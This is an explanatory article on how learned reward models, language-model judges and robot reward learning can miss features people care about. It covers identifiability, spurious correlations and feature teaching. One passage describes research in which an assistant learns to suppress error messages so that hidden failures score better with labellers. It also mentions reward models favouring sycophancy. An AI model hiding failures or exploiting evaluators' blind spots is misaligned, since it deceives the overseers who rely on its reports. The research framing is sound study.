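# Do learned reward models and language-model judges solve the problem of missing value features?

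## What is a missing value feature, and what replaces the hand-written list?

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number, with higher numbers for better situations. Engineers use reward functions to set a machine's goals. For example, a robot plans the movement with the highest total reward, and developers train a chatbot towards the answers that score best. Writing a good reward function by hand is difficult because people care about many things at once and mention few of them. In reward learning, engineers try to learn the function from people instead, by watching what they do, letting them correct the machine, or asking which of two results they prefer. One branch, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

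A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation or text on which a reward can depend, such as a car's speed, a cup's height or a reply's politeness. A missing value feature is something people care about that the reward does not respond to, or responds to far too weakly. When designers listed features by hand, the usual cause of a missing one was that somebody had forgotten to write it down. Large neural networks now do much of the work of choosing features, without a written list. It is an open question whether this removes the omissions or moves them where they are harder to see.

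### Weights and features

The classical form of a learned reward is a weighted sum:

R(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₙφₙ(s)

Here s is the state of the world, φ(s) is the list of feature values in that state, and θ holds one weight per feature. A weight of zero means indifference and a negative weight means dislike. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) used this form to study when a robot should follow orders. Robotics researchers still use it, for instance in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026).

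To learn θ from people, a machine needs some theory of how behaviour reveals preferences. The common choice is to treat people as noisily rational: they lean towards high-reward actions but make mistakes. For a path τ, with Φ(τ) standing for the features added up along it, the assumption reads

p(τ | θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(τ))

so a path worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely. Given some demonstrations, the learner looks for the weights that make them probable.

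All of this effort goes into θ, but the list φ has to be in place before the first demonstration. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* calls that assumption "often unrealistic" in the changing places where people live. Each choice of weights gives one candidate reward, and the set of rewards a learner can consider is its hypothesis space. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe a feature list as a truncation, because spanning every possible reward function would take infinitely many features and a finite list keeps only a few. They add that applying a more powerful formula to the same features does not help. A neural network that receives only the height of a cup can learn any curve over heights, but it cannot take a laptop into account.

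### A push that teaches the wrong wish

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and its path runs over an open laptop. The owner pushes the arm aside. The only feature on the robot's list is height above the table.

At ten points along the path, the cup is 0.20 metres above the table, so the heights add up to 2.0 metres. A push on a jointed arm is rarely level, and this one lifts the cup by 0.05 metres at four of the points, raising the total to 2.2 metres. The push also moves the cup well clear of the laptop, which was its only purpose.

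| Feature (sum over ten points, in metres) | Planned path | Path after the push | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table (on the list) | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Distance from the laptop (not on the list) | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |

A standard way to learn from corrections moves each weight in the direction in which the person moved the feature:

new θ = old θ + α(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

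where α sets the size of the step. (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, write the objective as a cost to minimise, so their version has a minus sign.) If the robot starts out indifferent to height and α is 1, the weight on height goes from 0 to 0.2. The robot has now learned that its owner likes cups held high. On the next trip it lifts the cup as far as the arm will reach and carries it over the laptop exactly as before, with further to fall.

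If the owner had pushed slightly downwards, the robot would have learned to prefer carrying the cup low. If the push had been perfectly level, the robot would have learned nothing. If distance from the laptop had been on the list, the original push would have produced a weight of 1.0 on that distance as well as the accidental 0.2 on height, and the robot's next path would mostly have avoided the laptop.

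Bobu, Bajcsy and their co-workers tested whether this happens with real people and a real robot arm. In their first experiment, 12 people each gave a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup a push meant to change one thing: its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during the pushes. The researchers replayed the recorded pushes afterwards, varying which features the robot's model contained. Pushes aimed at an unlisted feature still shifted the listed ones by non-negligible amounts, like the stray 0.2 in the example.

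The main study gave 12 participants four tasks. In two, the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it gripped the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot's list included the feature that needed correcting, and in the other it didn't. Each participant worked with two learners. One applied the rule above in full to every push. The other first estimated how efficiently the push changed a listed feature, and made a smaller update when the push was inefficient. Somebody who wants a cup lower pushes straight down, so a mostly sideways push is weak evidence about height. The study measured regret, defined here as the difference in feature values between the robot's path and the best path under the true objective.

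When the feature was missing, the cautious learner had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the two learners did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious version (p = 0.0046), but they saw no significant difference in whether the robot finished the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood them (p = 0.46). These results fit the method, which keeps the robot from learning a false preference but cannot supply the true one. The study is good evidence that the mechanism is real. It is weak evidence about how often the mechanism would trouble people at home, because the sample was small, ten of the twelve participants had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them what to want.

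In a follow-up study, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot's list of features covered efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop, but not distance from a person's body. From one starting position, the robot's belief stayed spread over all the candidate explanations at low confidence, as one would hope. From another, some demonstrations also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and a demonstration of this kind made the robot highly confident that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, but it still leaned towards that explanation.

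### Uncertain about the weights, certain about the list

Philosophers use the term "moral uncertainty" for being unsure which ethical view is right, as opposed to being unsure about the facts. Reward learning appears to give machines a version of this uncertainty. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an influential formal model, a human knows the reward function and a robot does not. The robot is scored by the human's actual reward, so it has a motive to find out what the human wants. Uncertainty about values becomes ordinary uncertainty about the reward function's parameter, θ, which evidence can reduce.

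The problem comes from Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of a hypothesis proportional to its old probability times how well it predicted the data. If the old probability is zero, so is the new one, whatever the data. In the cup example, if the robot splits its belief evenly between "the owner likes the cup high" and "the owner likes the cup low", and the observed push has a probability of 0.02 under the first and 0.01 under the second, the robot ends up 67% confident in "high" and 33% in "low". The push would have had a probability of 0.90 under "the owner wants the cup clear of the laptop", 45 times its probability under "high", but that hypothesis started at zero and stays there. As Bobu and colleagues put it in the 2018 study, such methods reason about which hypothesis is correct and never about whether any of them is. A person in moral doubt can suspect that the right view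 is one nobody has thought of yet, but the standard Bayesian learner cannot represent that possibility.

The guarantee in Milli and colleagues has a matching condition: the robot's estimate converges on the true θ if the prior gives the true θ some probability. They also worked out what happens when the prior gives it none. Suppose three actions have feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a person orders the middle one. Whatever the weights, one of the outer actions scores at least as well, so a robot that acts on its own estimate will not carry out the order. The person may have an excellent reason that depends on a third feature, such as a laptop in the way of both outer actions. In general, Milli and her co-authors found that a robot with missing features obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that just follows instructions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*,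 also from 2017, addresses a related worry. It drops the assumption that the system knows everything about the human's reward function except θ, so the formula that uses θ may itself be wrong.

In the analysis by Milli and colleagues, extra features did much less damage than missing ones. A robot with irrelevant features on its list obeyed more often and still gained more value than a blindly obedient one. They advised erring towards the more complex model, and the field has since moved a long way in that direction.

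### Three replacements for the list

Deep IRL also learns from behaviour, but without a hand-written list of features. A neural network receives the raw state, which may be camera images or the positions of everything in the room, and must learn both which aspects matter and how much. In the simulated kitchen-table task in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), for example, the raw state is 19 numbers giving the position and rotation of the gripper, the table, the laptop and the person. Distance from the laptop isn't one of these numbers, but a network can compute it from them. However, Bobu and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that because the network is so flexible, a great many reward functions explain the same demonstrations, and only large and varied sets of demonstrations can distinguish between them.

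Reward models do a similar job for text. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network learns to give every answer a score, r, such that the scores predict the choices. The Bradley-Terry model links the two: P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 predict that people pick the first answer 73% of the time, as do scores of 12 and 11. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Developers usually build the network by adding a scalar head to an existing language model, called the base model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The base model turns the prompt and answer into a long vector of numbers, its final hidden state. The head is a small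 linear layer that turns this vector into one number, the reward.

The third replacement, the language-model judge, may need no training on comparisons. Someone prompts a language model to grade an answer or to choose between two. Lambert reproduces an early, widely copied prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria and instructs the judge to ignore length. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes judges that typically rely on implicit criteria from those that follow a rubric, an explicit set of written criteria. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), developers increasingly train on judges' grades where correctness can't be checked automatically. The reward then depends partly on which model applies the criteria. The study compared five judge models in medical and scientific training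 and found that changing the judge alone made a substantial difference to the quality of the trained model.

A reward model still has the form θ·φ, because its scalar head computes a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state, which replaces φ. No designer chose those entries individually, and they have no labels. The score can depend on something only if the hidden state encodes it.

### Inexpressible and unidentified features

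A feature can be missing from a learned reward in two ways, and each needs a different fix. The first is that the feature is inexpressible, meaning that no reward in the hypothesis space can depend on it. For the robot that measures only height, distance from the laptop is inexpressible. More pushes would not help, so someone has to give the robot a new input.

An unidentified feature is one that the model can represent but whose weight the training data do not settle. For example, a robot with a neural network and the positions of every object can represent distance from the laptop. Hwang and colleagues list four things it could learn from a single demonstration that curves round the laptop and passes near the person: stay close to the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or draw curved paths. All four rewards fit the demonstration, and more demonstrations help only if they vary in ways that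 distinguish between them. Which of them the robot learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one explanation over others that fit the data equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that a learner's bias can make some rewards unlikely to be learned even though they fit all of its data.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lists mental load, movements that are physically hard to demonstrate, and training that never covers some situations among the reasons people leave such gaps. Comparisons of text leave another gap because a preference label records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the training signal for Bradley-Terry models does not show which dimensions decided a comparison or how much each counted, so the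 model has to infer this from patterns across many similar examples. If honest answers in the data also tend to be long, the labels alone may not reveal whether people were rewarding honesty or length.

To the owner of the laptop, the two failures look alike, since in both cases the coffee travels over the keyboard.

### Cure or relocation

One answer to the missing-feature problem is that large learned models cure it. With rich inputs and big networks, they can express far more features than any designer could list. Pretraining on human writing also biases them towards considerations that people actually have, so less has to be learned from later training data. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a system that relies on this bias. When a user complains, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop to the robot's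 features, then broadens the feature to electronics in general, which the user never mentioned. The paper justifies this on the grounds that language models learn from human-generated data and have reasonable expectations about what people share. If this is right, the remaining omissions are mostly due to a shortage of data and should become fewer as models and datasets grow.

The rival answer is that features still go missing, but for different reasons. The pretraining text may say little about a feature, the comparisons may never vary it by itself, or the model may learn a simpler feature that happened to occur with it. Bobu and colleagues argued in 2018 that the problem isn't specific to hand-made features, because any model will at some point fail to capture why a person did something. In their 2020 follow-up, they warn that a more expressive hypothesis space makes it easier for some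 wrong hypothesis to explain what a person did, so the robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise. That makes the gap harder to detect, and an undetected gap can become harmful once a system optimises the reward hard. A designer who could notice that laptops are absent from a list of three features has no such list to check in a hidden state.

The dispute is mainly about unidentified features. Both sides can accept that a modern network can represent distance from a laptop, honesty, or the interests of somebody outside the conversation. They disagree about whether training gives these features roughly the weight that people give them. An experiment can provide direct evidence by changing the thing people care about, holding everything else fixed, and measuring how much the reward changes.

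## How can a feature be missing from a network that can represent any reward?

A large enough neural network can approximate practically any function of its inputs, but the reward it learns can still lack a feature, because a feature can drop out at any step in building the reward model. Developers decide what the network reads, a base model turns the text into numbers, somebody picks pairs of answers to compare, people label the pairs, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the scores predict the labels.

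Suppose a company trains a reward model to score code written by an AI assistant. Its customers want code that works and has no security holes. The score can fail to account for security in five ways.

### Before the first comparison

The simplest way is for the input to leave the feature out. A script that accepts user input without checking it is harmless on one person's computer but dangerous on a public website. If the reward model receives the script but not where it will run, it cannot represent the danger, just as the robot that measured only height could not represent the laptop. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a causal diagram where some features affect the true reward but never reach the learner.

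A learner can sometimes fill such a gap by guessing. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the learner keeps a probability for each hidden state of the world and replaces every feature with its average, weighted by those probabilities. If the request mentions a login page, the reward model could put the chance of a public website at 90% and give the script 90% of the full penalty. The accuracy of the guess depends on the clues available. The paper analyses how a wrong model of the world distorts the probabilities, then the averaged features and finally the learned reward.

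A feature can also be present in the network's input but missing from the hidden state used to compute the reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the case where training adjusts only the scalar head. A safe script and an unsafe one with identical hidden states would then always get the same score. Exact matches are unlikely in a modern model, but a near match can have much the same effect. If the two hidden states differ by only 0.01 along a single direction, the head needs a weight of 200 in that direction to score the safe script 2 points higher. Training that starts from small weights, or penalises large ones, may stop long before reaching that weight. Developers can also keep training the base model, as Zhu and colleagues note was done for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The network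 can then learn to make the two hidden states more different, provided the labels depend on the difference between the scripts.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) give a condition under which a model's features are rich enough to represent people's reward. People judge situations by their own features, and the model has a different and usually larger set. If a single linear map turns the model's features into the people's features, both for situations and for what people believe about them, then some weights on the model's features reproduce the people's reward exactly. But Lang and Forré also prove that feedback leaves the reward at least as ambiguous under the model's features as under the people's own. A large hidden state therefore makes the hypothesis space more likely to contain the right reward, but doesn't make that reward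 easier to identify from feedback.

### A feature that never varies

Now suppose the hidden state does encode security, but the comparisons never test it. The Bradley-Terry loss shows what happens. Write Δφ for the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. With a reward of θ·φ, the loss on one pair is

ℓ(θ) = −log σ(θ·Δφ)

The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so the slope of the loss with respect to a single weight θₖ is

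∂ℓ/∂θₖ = −(1 − σ(θ·Δφ)) Δφₖ

and a step of gradient descent, with step size α, is

θₖ ← θₖ + α(1 − σ(θ·Δφ)) Δφₖ

The factor in brackets is the probability the model gave to the answer people rejected, so a surprising label moves the weights further. The last factor is the difference between the two answers in feature k. If that difference is zero in every pair, every step adds zero to the feature's weight, and the weight keeps its initial value.

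If all the company's comparisons come from short programming puzzles that never involve a network or a password, no pair differs in security. Training on a million more such puzzles would not change the reward model's weight on security, which would stay at its starting value, perhaps zero or a small random number.

In practice, many developers add weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unused weights towards zero. When the base model is also being trained, updates made for other reasons can change how the score responds to security, and no label corrects a change in the wrong direction.

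When two answers respond to the same prompt, any feature that has the same value in both cancels out of Δφ, the difference between their features. If both answers in every pair comply with the request, the labels contain no information about whether the assistant should have refused.

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) states that comparisons identify the weights of a linear reward if and only if the feature differences between the compared items span the whole feature space. In its model, people compare two items only on the features that stand out in that pair, so a difference that doesn't stand out adds nothing to the span.

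With finite data, the boundary between learned and missing features is gradual. Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the learned weights, and the bound is looser for features or combinations of features that seldom differ within a pair. Suppose correctness differs by one unit in every pair, while security differs by one unit in one pair in 10,000, independently of everything else. The bound for security is then 100 times looser than the bound for correctness. To make it as tight as the current bound for correctness, the company would need 10,000 times as many comparisons.

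### What unlimited comparisons would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what unlimited data would leave undetermined about a reward. They assumed that people compare complete histories of a system's behaviour, each beginning in a possible starting state, and that their noisy choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Infinitely many such comparisons determine the reward except for two kinds of change.

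The first is potential shaping, which assigns each state a number called its potential, adds reward when the system moves to a state with higher potential, and subtracts reward when it moves to one with lower potential. Here these adjustments change every history's total reward by the same constant, so the best behaviour stays the same. The second is any change to the reward for events that can't occur in any history in that world.

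Although the comparisons only partially identify the reward, every reward that fits them recommends the same behaviour in the environment where people made them. This result requires people's choices to follow the assumed noise model exactly, and repeated comparisons of every pair of histories. It also applies only to that environment. Skalse and colleagues point out that if a system moves to an environment with very different reachable states, the learned reward there will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias.

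Demonstrations narrow down the reward less than comparisons do. The same paper proves that demonstrations from a noisily rational person can't distinguish between reward functions that divide the reward differently among an action's possible results but have the same average. For example, a robot might carry coffee past a laptop and spill it 10% of the time. One reward function gives −10 for a spill and 0 for a dry crossing. Another gives −1 for every crossing, whether or not the coffee spills. Both average −1, so demonstrations in that kitchen fit both equally well. In a second kitchen with a slippery floor, half of all crossings end in a spill, so the first reward averages −5 while the second still averages −1. No number of demonstrations in the first kitchen would have revealed that the second reward doesn't respond to spills.

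*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes a moderate view of such results, arguing that training on human feedback can produce useful behaviour even though the comparisons only partly determine the underlying reward.

### A feature that always comes with another

In the fourth case, security varies, but only together with another feature. Suppose the safer script in the company's data is always the one with longer and tidier comments. The numbers that follow are calculated for illustration, not measured.

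In every training pair, the safer script scores 1 unit higher on security, which people value, and 3 units higher on commenting, a surface feature, so the difference is (1, 3). People's true weights are (2, 0), so they favour the safer script by 2×1 + 0×3 = 2 and choose it with probability σ(2) = 0.88.

Training starts from weights of (0, 0). By the update rule, every step is a multiple of (1, 3), forwards when people choose the safer script and backwards when they don't. The weights therefore stay on the line (t, 3t), where the margin is t×1 + 3t×3 = 10t. The model matches the people's 88% when 10t = 2, so the weights settle at (0.2, 0.6).

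| Weights on (security, comments) | Chooses safer script, training pair (1, 3) | Chooses safer script, swapped pair (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the true weights | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0.2, 0.6), found by gradient descent | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| (−1, 1), also a perfect fit | 0.88 | 0.02 |

In the swapped pair, the safer script is the one with sparse comments. It still scores higher under the true weights, but under the learned weights its margin is 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6, so the learned model chooses it only 17% of the time. Any weights that satisfy θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 2 fit the training data equally well, including those in the last row, which penalise security. Gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest vector on that line, which has three times as much weight on comments as on security because the training scripts differ three times as much in comments.

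The mistake would barely show up on an ordinary test set. If 1% of the test pairs are swapped, a model with the true weights agrees with people's choices 88.1% of the time, and the model with the wrong weights agrees 87.3% of the time. A good fit also doesn't show that the input was complete. If the model could not read anything related to security, a weight of 2/3 on comments alone would also give a margin of 2 on every training pair.

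Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) set out the general theory for linear rewards in *Selective Tie Learning*. They work with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on comparisons and leaves the reward implicit. A surface feature can gain weight because winning answers have more of it on average, or because it is correlated with features people care about. Both causes lie in the source of the pairs, so more pairs from the same source do not remove the effect. The paper names verbosity and sycophancy among the surface features that predict people's labels in language-model data. In robotics, Tien and colleagues found that a simulated feeding robot's reward favoured moving the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head, because in nearly all its training examples the spoon approached from the front.

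Developers can make the problem worse by discarding comparisons that labellers decline to judge. A labeller may decline to choose when two goals conflict, such as speed and safety in a car. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that discarding these pairs is a common workaround, and they argue that the refusals are informative because they show where goals conflict. Discarding them also leaves mostly pairs in which the faster car was at least as safe, and these provide little evidence of how much speed people would give up for safety.

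### A feature the labellers do not express

Up to this point the labels have reflected what people care about. They may not, because people can only judge what they notice.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Labellers compare its attempts but see only a log of each. The assistant can add a short instruction that discards error messages. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, a labeller thinks either that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or that the assistant never tried to install it. If the labeller considers the first explanation unlikely enough, the hidden failure looks better than an honest error message, and the learned reward favours hiding errors.

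They prove a general version for cases where the situation fully determines what labellers observe. They compare a policy that labellers wrongly rate as best with a truly best policy that labellers rate lower. Compared with the second policy, the first must cause people to overestimate its results more, give up real performance to stop people underestimating it, or both.

A developer who knows exactly what labellers believe when they read each log can sometimes, but not always, correct for their limited view. A labeller's choice depends on the average value of the histories they think possible, so any change to the reward that preserves all those averages also preserves all the labels. Lang and colleagues prove that infinitely many comparisons would rule out every other change except adding a constant. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the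 assistant was suppressing errors. The labels determine only the average reward of the two kinds of success, so a reward that gives error-hiding a very high value can still fit them. In a second example, about an assistant that can write overlong logs, no such ambiguity remains.

They also ran four small simulations. Standard training didn't find the best behaviour in any of them, while training that accounted for the labeller's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the reward was still ambiguous according to the theory, and they attributed the success to luck.

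Lang and Forré restate the problem in terms of features, and one of their examples closely resembles the company's. An evaluator scores four pieces of code and overlooks a security hole in one of them. Because the evaluator perceives no holes in any of the four, a reward that adds a bonus for security holes still fits the scores perfectly. This is the zero-difference argument applied to the features the evaluator perceives instead of the real ones.

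A fifth piece of code, with a hole that the evaluator spots, is enough to determine the weight, but only if the learner is given what the evaluator believed each time. Suppose the learner instead treats both holes as noticed. One hole lowered the score by the full penalty and the other didn't lower it at all, so a least-squares fit averages the two effects and learns half the true penalty.

People also overlook things that are in plain sight. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ. Here Δ is the difference in value that a person would find after careful thought, β is the share of that difference that affects the choice, given how closely they actually look, and η is a default leaning, for example towards a familiar format. If Δ is 2, β is 0.05 and there is no default leaning, the better answer wins 52.5% of the time. A Δ of only 0.1 produces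 the same split under full attention. A Bradley-Terry model learns a difference of 0.1 in both cases, although the difference in the first was large but easy to miss.

Xing proves that choice frequencies alone cannot separate reward, attention and default leanings. For any candidate reward, some combination of attention and leanings reproduces the observed choices, so a larger network, a prior over rewards or more labels of the same kind would not recover the right one. The proof allows attention and leanings to differ freely from pair to pair, so a developer with good grounds for assuming more regularity could do better.

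The evidence that attention varies this much in practice is mixed. In 15,001 votes on pairs of chatbots, Xing found a pattern that could not be explained by giving each chatbot a single score (p = 0.008), but the misfit was small and could also come from pooling different voters and prompts. In a laboratory task, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and sensitivity to the same gap varied sixfold between people. This is clear evidence that perception of tilted bars is uneven, but the task did not test how people judge answers to questions.

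### What more varied data can fix

When a feature is missing because it never varies in the data, or always varies with another feature, broader data largely solves the problem. If the calculation also includes some swapped pairs labelled by the same people, the weights have to satisfy both θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 2 and θ₁ − 3θ₂ = 2, and only (2, 0) does. Even a small share of swapped pairs can determine the weights, given enough data and training.

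The extra data have to be different in kind from the original data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) compares learners on up to 2,000 preference queries and reports that standard methods improved slightly and then plateaued, because additional samples reinforced their reliance on spurious features.

Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs that differ in the directions past data covered worst. Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs that match in everything people care about but differ in a surface feature, with the winner chosen at random. Training on a tie between two equally safe scripts, one with long comments, moves the weight on comments towards zero. The weight on security then rises so that the model still separates the ordinary pairs by the same margin. But their method of making ties requires knowing how to change the surface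 feature while leaving the rest roughly intact, so someone must already suspect that feature. Broad, untidy data have an advantage here because they may happen to break a correlation that nobody had thought of.

Varied data can also help when the base model does not separate two cases, as long as developers keep training the base model and the labels depend on the distinction. If they freeze the base model, only a different representation will help. When the input never records a feature, more comparisons only give a more precise average over cases the model cannot tell apart. The company would have to state in the reward model's input where the code will run.

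Variety in the examples helps least when the labellers miss the feature. In Xing's model, deciding which of two answers is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least two labels when the real gap between the answers is 2 and the labellers' attention to the feature, β, is full. It takes at least 325 labels when β is 0.05, and no number is enough when β is zero. Choosing the pairs more cleverly doesn't help unless it also raises attention. New examples help if labellers notice the feature in some of them and the developer can work out which ones.

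Otherwise the developer needs another kind of evidence. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each resolves something the other doesn't, but they add that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that asking people to choose the best of three options reveals correlations between preferences that pairwise choices cannot. In the task with the bars, the choices carried almost no information about the size of the gap, but response times did, so a slow decision could help to distinguish a near-tie from a large difference. Developers can also ask labellers for their reasons, as the study of reason-augmented feedback did. This helps to separate security from tidy comments when the labeller had security in mind, but not when the labeller missed the security hole.

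## What happened when robots stopped relying on hand-chosen features?

In robot experiments, researchers can measure a missing feature directly because they write the true reward themselves and hide it from the learner. They can then compare the learned reward with the true one in thousands of situations, including ones that nobody demonstrated. They can't do this for answers to open questions, since nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good. The true rewards in robot experiments, however, fit on one line and have only a few features, so these studies are tests of principle and weak evidence about robots in real homes.

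### Teaching a feature by hand

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) starts with a robot whose feature list is too short. When the robot has low confidence that any listed feature explains a person's push, it stops and asks the person to teach it a new one. The person does this with feature traces, which are movements from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person puts the gripper directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

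The trace gives only an order, in which each point should score higher than every later point, so nobody has to put a number on closeness. A neural network takes the raw state as input and learns to predict that order. It uses the same Bradley-Terry model and loss as a reward model, but applies them to one feature instead of the whole reward.

Suppose an untrained network gives 0.5 to a point above the laptop and 1.0 to a point well clear of it. It therefore assigns a 38% probability to the correct order, and the loss is 0.97. If training swapped the two values, the probability would rise to 62% and the loss would fall to 0.47.

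A short movement yields a lot of data this way. A trace of 31 points, the average length in the later experiments, contains 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces contain 4,650. A second term in the loss keeps the values consistent across traces. All the starting points should share one high value and all the end points one low value, so the network should give any pair of starting points, or any pair of end points, a probability of 50%.

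The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then returns to the push that its earlier features could not explain and updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the earlier coffee cup example, that feature would be distance from the laptop, so the robot would no longer learn from the accidental lift to hold cups high.

### Traces against deep IRL

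Bobu and colleagues reported the full comparison with deep IRL in 2022. They used a seven-jointed arm and described its state with 27 numbers that gave the positions of its joints and the objects around it. In each of three cases, the robot had two features and lacked a third. The missing feature was horizontal distance from a laptop, height above the table, or distance from a person, with more room needed in front of the person than at the side. Of the two features the robot had, the true reward weighted one equally with the missing feature and gave no weight to the other, the angle of the cup.

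The comparison method, deep maximum-entropy IRL, also received the known features but had to learn the rest of the reward from complete demonstrations. Training raises the reward of demonstrated paths and lowers the reward of paths that score highly under the current reward, until the two sets look alike. To make the comparison fair, the researchers picked varied starting points and goals, aimed some demonstrations at the missing feature, and gave deep IRL more data, averaging 61 states per demonstration against 31 per trace.

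To measure reward error, the researchers rescaled each learned reward to run from 0 to 1 and compared it with the true reward at 10,000 arm positions. The rewards learned with traces were closer to the true reward than deep IRL's at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). Their error also fell steadily as traces were added, while deep IRL's error showed no such trend and depended heavily on which demonstrations it received. The researchers then planned paths between 100 random start and goal pairs. The trace-based method's paths scored better under the true reward (p = 0.0001).

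In the 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues checked that deep IRL soon produced behaviour very close to its demonstrations, so it had learned from them. Its errors appeared elsewhere in the space. It learned roughly where the laptop or the person was, but not how to trade off distance from either against the other feature.

In a further experiment, both methods learned rewards from scratch, with one, two or three features. Deep IRL received ten demonstrations per feature. The other method received ten traces per feature, plus one demonstration per feature to set the weights. When height above the table was the only feature, deep IRL's paths were as good as the other method's. On the two- and three-feature rewards together, they were significantly worse (p = 0.0097).

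These results cover a narrow range of conditions. The researchers acknowledge that far more demonstrations might have closed the gap. The deep IRL network was also small and started from random weights, so it had no prior knowledge of what people tend to care about. The experiment is good evidence that raw inputs and a flexible model are not enough when data are scarce, but it doesn't show how a reward model built on a pretrained language model would do.

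With traces, too, people still had to choose the inputs. A full description of the scene took 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the feature network often picked up accidental correlations among them. The researchers cut the description to 36 numbers, but even then they got good results only by training on positions alone or orientations alone, depending on the feature. An automatic rule chose correctly between the two about 85% of the time. For the feature about passing between two objects, the network reproduced the fine detail only when its input was limited to nine numbers, the positions of the gripper and the two objects, and choosing those nine requires already knowing a good deal about the missing feature.

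### When novices do the teaching

The researchers had collected all of those traces themselves. They also recruited 12 people with technical backgrounds who were new to the method to teach three features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, the participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features had much lower errors than an untrained network and did not differ significantly from the experts' features (p = 0.0964), but with only 12 participants, this is weak evidence that the two were equally good.

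When one feature was missing, the novices' features still led to more accurate rewards than deep IRL (p < 0.0001), even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations from the physical arm. The advantage disappeared when the whole reward had to come from novice-taught features. Bobu and colleagues suggest this is partly because three-dimensional distances are hard to judge on a flat screen. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the study on a real arm.

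The novices also had help that a home user would lack. Experts supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights, and the researchers told each participant which feature to teach. The study therefore shows that people can teach a feature once someone has named it, but it did not test whether they would notice that one was missing. The researchers doubt that people would know how to trace something as abstract as comfort, since it is unclear where a movement from "very comfortable" to "not at all comfortable" should begin.

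### A language model names the missing feature

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, gave the job of finding features to a language model, GPT-4o. Their method, ALGAE, repeats five steps:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current features and weights.
2. GPT-4o receives this path, a person's demonstration, and a description of the task and the scene. It names one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
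3. GPT-4o writes code that calculates the feature from the robot's state.
4. Ordinary IRL refits all the weights to the demonstrations.
5. The robot plans again. If the new path is close enough to the demonstration, the loop ends. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

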